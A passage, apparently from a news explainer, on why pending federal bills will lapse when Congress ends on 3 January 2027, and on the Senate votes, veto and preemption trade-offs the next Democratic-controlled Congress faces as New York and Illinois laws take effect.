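Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any not enacted when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of a law that leaves states free to go further. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, so supporters will still need Republican votes and may have to accept some preemption to get them. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress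 begins, so it will be deciding whether to displace three state laws already in force.
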